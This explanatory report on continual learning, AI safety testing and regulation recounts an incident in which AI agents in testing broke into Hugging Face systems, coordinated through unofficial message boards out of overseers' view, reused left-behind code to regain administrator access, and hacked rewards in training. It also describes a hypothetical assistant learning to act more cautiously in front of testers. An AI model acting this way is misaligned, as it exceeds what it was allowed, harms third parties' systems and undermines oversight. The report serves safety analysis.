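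The agents built on each other's work throughout, and needed only text to do so. The agent that started the message board had little of its computing budget left, so it sent its research notes to a new agent with the same task and a larger budget. The new agent later coordinated hundreds of others. Some agents set up folders as personal inboxes, and others did the same after seeing them. A message could also lead an agent to drop its objections. One agent stopped before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but continued after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

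The weights were almost certainly fixed during the attack, although neither account says so outright. Both describe the July runs as evaluations, and neither mentions any gradient steps based on them. OpenAI distinguishes these runs from earlier training runs, in which rewards had reinforced cheating. OpenAI may have been training other checkpoints at the same time, since it didn't stop all training related to the main model until 25 July, but that would not have changed the weights of the copies being tested.

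Agents had created a message board in Artifactory during training in May. On 6 July, after an outage, OpenAI switched to a rebuilt version of Artifactory, and the switch happened to erase all the messages. Testing resumed the next day, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. The habit persisted without the old messages, which suggests that training had put it into the weights. It's also possible that the agents simply had the same idea again, as models without this training might have.

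About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale to the public. On 19 July, agents running a third model found code and key material that the earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. The files gave these agents an ability that nobody had trained into their weights.

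OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its products, so customers would have been less likely to see this behaviour. In a later test, ChatGPT's software and instructions reduced the models' tendency to break into other systems by a factor of more than 100. This improvement came from changing what surrounded the model, so a test of the weights alone would not have predicted it. The incident is strong evidence against the claim that the danger lies mainly in changes to the weights after release.

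### Learning and acting before release

The habits behind the break-in developed during training. On 12 May an agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach, and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Another agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a high reward, so the next gradient steps made such behaviour more likely. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that as training went on, agents became more likely to probe systems outside their tasks and to share data without permission.

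OpenAI also trains its models to work in teams through an official messaging tool. It thinks the unofficial message boards began when the models applied this training to tasks they were supposed to do alone. The research model had also been trained to persist, which is useful on difficult tasks but harmful when the task is impossible.

Someone who thinks the danger lies in systems that keep learning could fairly object that these models were learning while they acted, since RL changes a model's weights just as live weight updating does. The incident therefore supports the broader claim that it is risky to let a system act on real infrastructure while RL is changing its weights. But that risk arises before release, so freezing the model afterwards cannot prevent it.

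OpenAI paused some of its RL in response to the break-in, and its largest planned run was still on hold when it published its findings on 26 August. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access in a separate incident. OpenAI has since run its frontier training without live internet access. No customer was using the research model, so a rule that applied only to released products would not have covered it.

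Anthropic also came to see training as part of the problem. MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its explanation of four incidents involving Claude. In three of them, models in a cybersecurity test reached real systems, and in July Anthropic described these as closer to operational failures. By the end of August, it had identified two alignment failures. To investigate how such failures arise, Anthropic's researchers trained a large model on 80 tasks in which it could earn rewards by cheating.

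### Faster corrections and readable memories

Continual learning could also make AI safer. If a frozen model behaves badly, its developer can change its instructions, block certain requests or withdraw the model, but can't change its weights until the next version. A model whose weights can change in service could receive extra training as soon as someone noticed the fault. Subramani and colleagues suggest that this could correct the fault more robustly than adding another line to the instructions. They also propose giving the model a little training in good character every day before it returns to service.

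There is some evidence that such corrections can be quick. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found that a few hundred harmless examples could restore good behaviour in a model that fine-tuning had misaligned. But the researchers already knew the model was misaligned, whereas a developer would first have to discover the fault. It also isn't clear that methods that are good at teaching a model new skills will be equally good at teaching it to behave well.

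With written memories, a monitor could also inspect what an agent has chosen to remember, as well as what it is doing now. If an agent's notes include a method for avoiding security checks, the developer might find it before the agent uses it. An agent with a good record of its past can also explain a decision it made last week better, provided it is honest. By contrast, some current systems remove the model's earlier reasoning from the context, so the model has to explain its actions without access to that reasoning.

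But people also have to notice and understand what the agents write. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left tens of thousands of messages in plain text on OpenAI's systems. An internal team had seen an agent use an earlier message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the outage in July didn't understand its significance. Afterwards, Wijk and colleagues spent about $400,000 of computing credits analysing the messages and the agents' transcripts. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading, although it was one of the models involved, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI says its current monitors, which read agents' reasoning automatically, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

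### Text, weights and the size of the change

The risks also depend on where the updates are stored and how much they can change a system from the version its developer tested. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Limited change | Unlimited change |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A short notes file that the developer clears after each project | A growing archive that thousands of agents read and write |
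| Weights | A small update that always starts from the original model and has to pass fixed tests of behaviour | Nightly training that always starts from the previous night's model |

A short notes file that only one agent uses is the easiest to control, since clearing it restores the tested model. A large shared archive is harder to control, even if every entry is readable, because a harmful note can reach many agents before anyone finds it. Nightly training is harder still, because nobody can isolate and delete a bad lesson, and later training builds on it.

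Limiting how many weights can change may not limit how much a model's behaviour changes. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) made a model with 14 billion weights broadly misaligned by training a single adapter of the smallest possible kind. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, such an adapter has only 8,192 numbers. Developers would therefore have to set limits on what the model does, such as a minimum rate of refusing harmful requests, not just on how many numbers change.

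Text is riskier than weights in one respect, because it is easier to copy. An agent whose character and knowledge are in a few files could send them to another computer and start a new agent there with the same instructions and memories. Someone copying an agent that had learned through its weights would have to steal a file of hundreds of gigabytes, or at least an adapter that works only with the right model. Subramani and colleagues still consider opaque shared memories the greater danger, and generally prefer agents that learn through text.

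Subramani and colleagues think AI companies are fairly unlikely to offer the public agents whose weights can change without limit, especially if agents with readable notes can do most office work. But the hardest research might require such changes, and competition from freely available models could push companies towards them. They think it plausible that companies would keep the most changeable agents for their own staff and a few trusted partners, and release tested snapshots to everyone else. The greatest risks from continual learning would then arise inside the laboratories, as the break-in at Hugging Face did.

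## Testing and regulating a model that changes after approval

A safety test applies to the weights, memory and instructions that a system had during the test. If a developer tests a model with an empty notes file and a customer uses it with a year of notes, the test covered a different system. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends testing the configuration that people will use, because memory settings and instructions can change what a fixed model does across sessions. Such testing is much harder if the system keeps changing through use.

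### How a test result goes out of date

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, a January 2026 post by Fazl Barez for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, CodeBot passes its tests. It refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security flaws and writes secure code by default.

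CodeBot could change a great deal over the next six months without anyone attacking it. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it as part of their work, so it gets better at exploiting them, and the original test now understates its hacking ability. Other users object when it refuses a request. Suppose 95 of every 100 who object are honest professionals. If training rewards user satisfaction, CodeBot learns to give in when users object, and it then helps the other five as well. It may also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and to answer them more cautiously than it answers customers. A new test would then make it look safer than it is.

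CodeBot is a thought experiment, so it isn't evidence of how fast real models would drift. The loss of refusals is plausible, though, because Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on ordinary, harmless examples weakened their refusals.

Barez treats stored memories as a separate and easier problem, because a developer can delete a harmful document. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), which Barez co-wrote with Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, also covers changes in memory and even changes within one long conversation. The broader view is better for testing, because a frozen model can behave dangerously after reading bad notes.

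### The cost of testing again

Developers can repeat automatic tests after every update, as Cursor does before it releases each checkpoint of Composer. But these can't replace slower tests, such as having experts try to get help with biological weapons from a model. If the experts need two weeks and the model changes every five hours, it will have changed 67 times before they finish.

Automatic tests are also expensive when failures are rare. If a model fails in one answer out of 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If 1,000 customers each have a separate version that changes daily, testing them all would take about 30 million answers a day. Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that developers can't test every update of a general-purpose system that learns separately for each user.

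Repeated testing can also make a test less reliable. A model that learns from all its conversations will learn from the testers' conversations too, and may learn to pass the tests rather than to behave safely. The developer can prevent this by testing a frozen copy and then deleting it. But if the developer keeps training until some version passes, that version may still be unsafe. Suppose each unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 unsafe versions passes is over 99%, even if none of them trained on the test.

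Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a system changes as it learns. Before release, the developer would let many copies learn from simulated users over many sessions, switching off the learning at intervals to test each copy. The tests would give some idea of how ordinary use tends to change the system's behaviour and how easily an attacker could steer a copy towards dangerous behaviour. The developer could also use the results to train a monitor that predicts how a customer's copy will behave later.

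These predictions may not work far ahead, because small differences between copies can grow. If a difference of 0.01% doubled with each session, it would exceed 10% after ten sessions. A system can also reinforce its own mistakes. For example, an agent that wrongly notes that a client likes risky investments may start to offer mostly risky ones, and the client's choices among them will seem to confirm the note. If this happens to one client in 10,000, a test with a few hundred simulated clients will probably miss it. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't know how serious these obstacles are in practice, and recommend experiments on today's products to find out.

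### Limits, logs and rollback

Barez suggests requiring a new test whenever a model moves too far from the version that passed the last one. It is hard to decide how to measure that distance. Distance in weights is easy to calculate but a poor guide to behaviour, since Turner, Soligo and colleagues made a model broadly misaligned with a tiny adapter.

Measuring changes in behaviour is better, but an average can hide a serious change. Suppose 5 of 1,000 test questions are about weapons, and the model goes from refusing all five to answering all five. Only 0.5% of its answers have changed, so a limit of 1% wouldn't trigger a new test. Developers would need to set separate limits for the most important behaviours and compare each version with the original, not just with yesterday's. The limits must also allow useful changes, such as different answers from a coding assistant that has learned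 a new library.

Barez also proposes detailed logs of what a model learns, which would help investigators find out when a fault began. When a model keeps written notes, testers can also measure the effect of each note. In *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026), researchers froze an agent's memory partway through a series of tasks, such as after 30 of 40 database tasks, and compared its results on later tasks with and without a given note. They repeated each comparison five times. If an agent does better without a note, the note is probably harmful. This method can miss a mistake that appears in two notes, because removing one leaves the other. With weight updates, a log can record what data the developer used, but not what the model learned from it.

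Another proposal is to divide a model into a stable part that keeps it safe and a changeable part that learns. Current models have no such division, and the weights that produce refusals are among those that further training changes. A developer can put a separate frozen filter around the model, as Anthropic does with Fable, and further training won't damage it. But the filter's designers built it for the model they tested, and Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that filters may miss new abilities and habits, or detect them too late.

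With rollback, the developer saves earlier versions and returns to one if something goes wrong. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest "circuit-breakers" that would pause or reverse learning when a monitor could no longer predict a system's behaviour. Rollback works only if someone notices the fault and knows roughly when it began. If a fault that began in March is discovered in June, returning to the last good version also discards everything useful the model has learned since. Rollback also can't undo what an agent has already done, such as sending emails or leaving notes that other agents still read.

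Testers could also look inside the model. If researchers knew which 50 internal features made a model refuse harmful requests, they could check those features after every update instead of trying thousands of prompts. Barez compares this to checking that a car's brakes are still connected, and thinks it might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changed. But current methods describe a fixed model, and researchers lack mature tools for following a feature through millions of updates. A feature could also survive while the model learned to bypass it, and the check would then give false reassurance.

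### Learning without changing the released file

*In-Cell Learning* offers an exact form of rollback for models whose developers have compressed each weight to four bits. Four bits can represent only 16 levels, so the developer rounds each weight to the nearest one. If the levels around a weight are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, every value between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to 0.2, and the released file records only that level. The method stores new knowledge by moving the weight within this interval, which the researchers call a cell. If training moves the weight from 0.2 to 0.24, rounding it restores 0.2.

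The model in use calculates each weight as

weight in use = released weight + room × tanh(learned adjustment)

The room is the distance from the released weight to the nearer edge of the cell, minus a small safety margin. Because tanh always gives a number between −1 and 1, and the room here is 0.049, the weight stays between 0.151 and 0.249 whatever training does. The developer distributes the learned adjustments in a separate file, and removing that file restores the released model exactly.

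The researchers prove that training can't push a weight out of its cell if the computer stores the numbers precisely enough. But in practice, one weight out of 1.4 billion left its cell at the sixth update in each of two long series of updates.

The method stored 83% to 99% of a collection of real facts in published Qwen3 and Gemma models. In another experiment, a model with 8 billion weights learned six tasks in turn, with replay of earlier material. It retained at least 92.8% of what it had first learned on each earlier task, but the amount it learned from each new task fell by about half over the series. Updates can also weaken general abilities. The score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell by 13.7 percentage points over one full cycle of updates.

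The updated model therefore behaves differently from the one that passed the tests, and the researchers don't claim that the original approval carries over. Even when every weight stays inside its cell, the change in behaviour can range from negligible to a complete breakdown. In one experiment, they took an update whose training had gone badly wrong and moved every weight back into its cell. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between at each step, was still 2.1 million, whereas choosing at random from a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens would give 250,000. When they instead moved the weights randomly by up to a quarter of the available room, perplexity rose only from 11.34 to 11.39.

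Each update also usually leaves less room in the cells for the next, so the developer eventually has to round the weights again and release a new file, which needs its own tests. Whether this cycle can continue indefinitely is an open question. The researchers also haven't shown that the updated model can run as efficiently as the original four-bit one, or that it can write working programs with a library it has just learned.

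### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act covers systems that learn in use. Article 3 defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The Act's main rules on continued learning apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or performs a safety function in a medical device. Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements.

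Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the developer didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If every learned change counted, a system that learned daily might need an assessment every day. The Act therefore exempts changes that the developer determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that the original assessment must have covered them. For example, the developer of a hiring tool could plan and test how the tool adapts to each company's job titles, then let it adapt without a new assessment.

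For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring, developers do the assessment themselves. The company that writes the plan therefore also judges whether later changes fit it.

Article 15 requires developers to eliminate the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased output affects its later input, or reduce it as far as possible. Suppose a hiring tool learns from the performance of the people a company hires. It gets no data on how the applicants it rejected would have done, so an early bias against some group can persist. The Act also requires developers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, and one of its recitals gives the risks from continued learning as a reason.

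Most of this has no practical effect yet. The definition in Article 3 has applied since February 2025, but in July 2026 the EU used Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 to postpone the main high-risk rules. Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to products such as medical devices. The exception in Article 43 wasn't postponed, so it keeps the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But it will have no practical effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set their requirements apply, because conformity assessments check systems against those requirements.

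High-risk systems on the market before those dates generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. A developer could argue that a learning system's design is its learning procedure, which stays the same however much the system learns. The new regulation doesn't settle this point.

### Planned changes to medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar scheme for medical devices. In December 2022 Congress gave it explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying for permission each time.

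The FDA's December 2024 guidance recommends that a plan describe the changes, give a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Suppose a program detects bleeding in brain scans. Its plan might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from new scanners and release the new version if it still finds at least 95% of the bleeds in a fixed set of scans. The guidance also allows for automatic changes and for versions that differ between hospitals, but the manufacturer has to plan for these too.

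An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020 along with a plan for modifying it. The software helps nurses and others without specialist training position an ultrasound probe to take pictures of the heart. The task is narrow, and cardiologists can judge whether the pictures are good enough, so the manufacturer can specify in advance what would count as an improvement.

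### Whether these rules fit a general-purpose model

Neither scheme fits a general-purpose model well. Both require a stated purpose, a description of the expected changes and a way to test them, and a general-purpose model has too many uses to specify all this. The model could learn little from its work under a plan that allowed it to learn only things like date formats, but a plan that allowed it to learn from any conversation would permit most of what went wrong with CodeBot. Planned changes suit a narrow product built on such a model better, like an assistant that learns how one hospital writes its discharge letters.

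The legal scope is also too narrow. The FDA's scheme covers software with a medical purpose, so it generally doesn't apply to a chatbot just because someone asks about a rash. The AI Act's exception for planned changes covers high-risk systems. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that the Act has separate provisions for general-purpose models, in Article 55. That article requires developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but it has no comparable rule on planned changes.

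The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is a better fit because it doesn't depend on a list of permitted changes. Companies that sign it agree to update a model's safety report if they have good reason to think the report's conclusions no longer hold. This could cover a model that drifts, but only if the company notices.

These rules may not apply at all to models that learn inside a laboratory. According to the EU AI Act's recitals, a developer that sells a system containing its own model has to meet the obligations for both the system and the model. But the model obligations don't apply if the use is purely internal, isn't essential to a product or service for others, and doesn't affect people's rights. A developer could therefore let a research model learn from its staff's work for months without having to meet those obligations.
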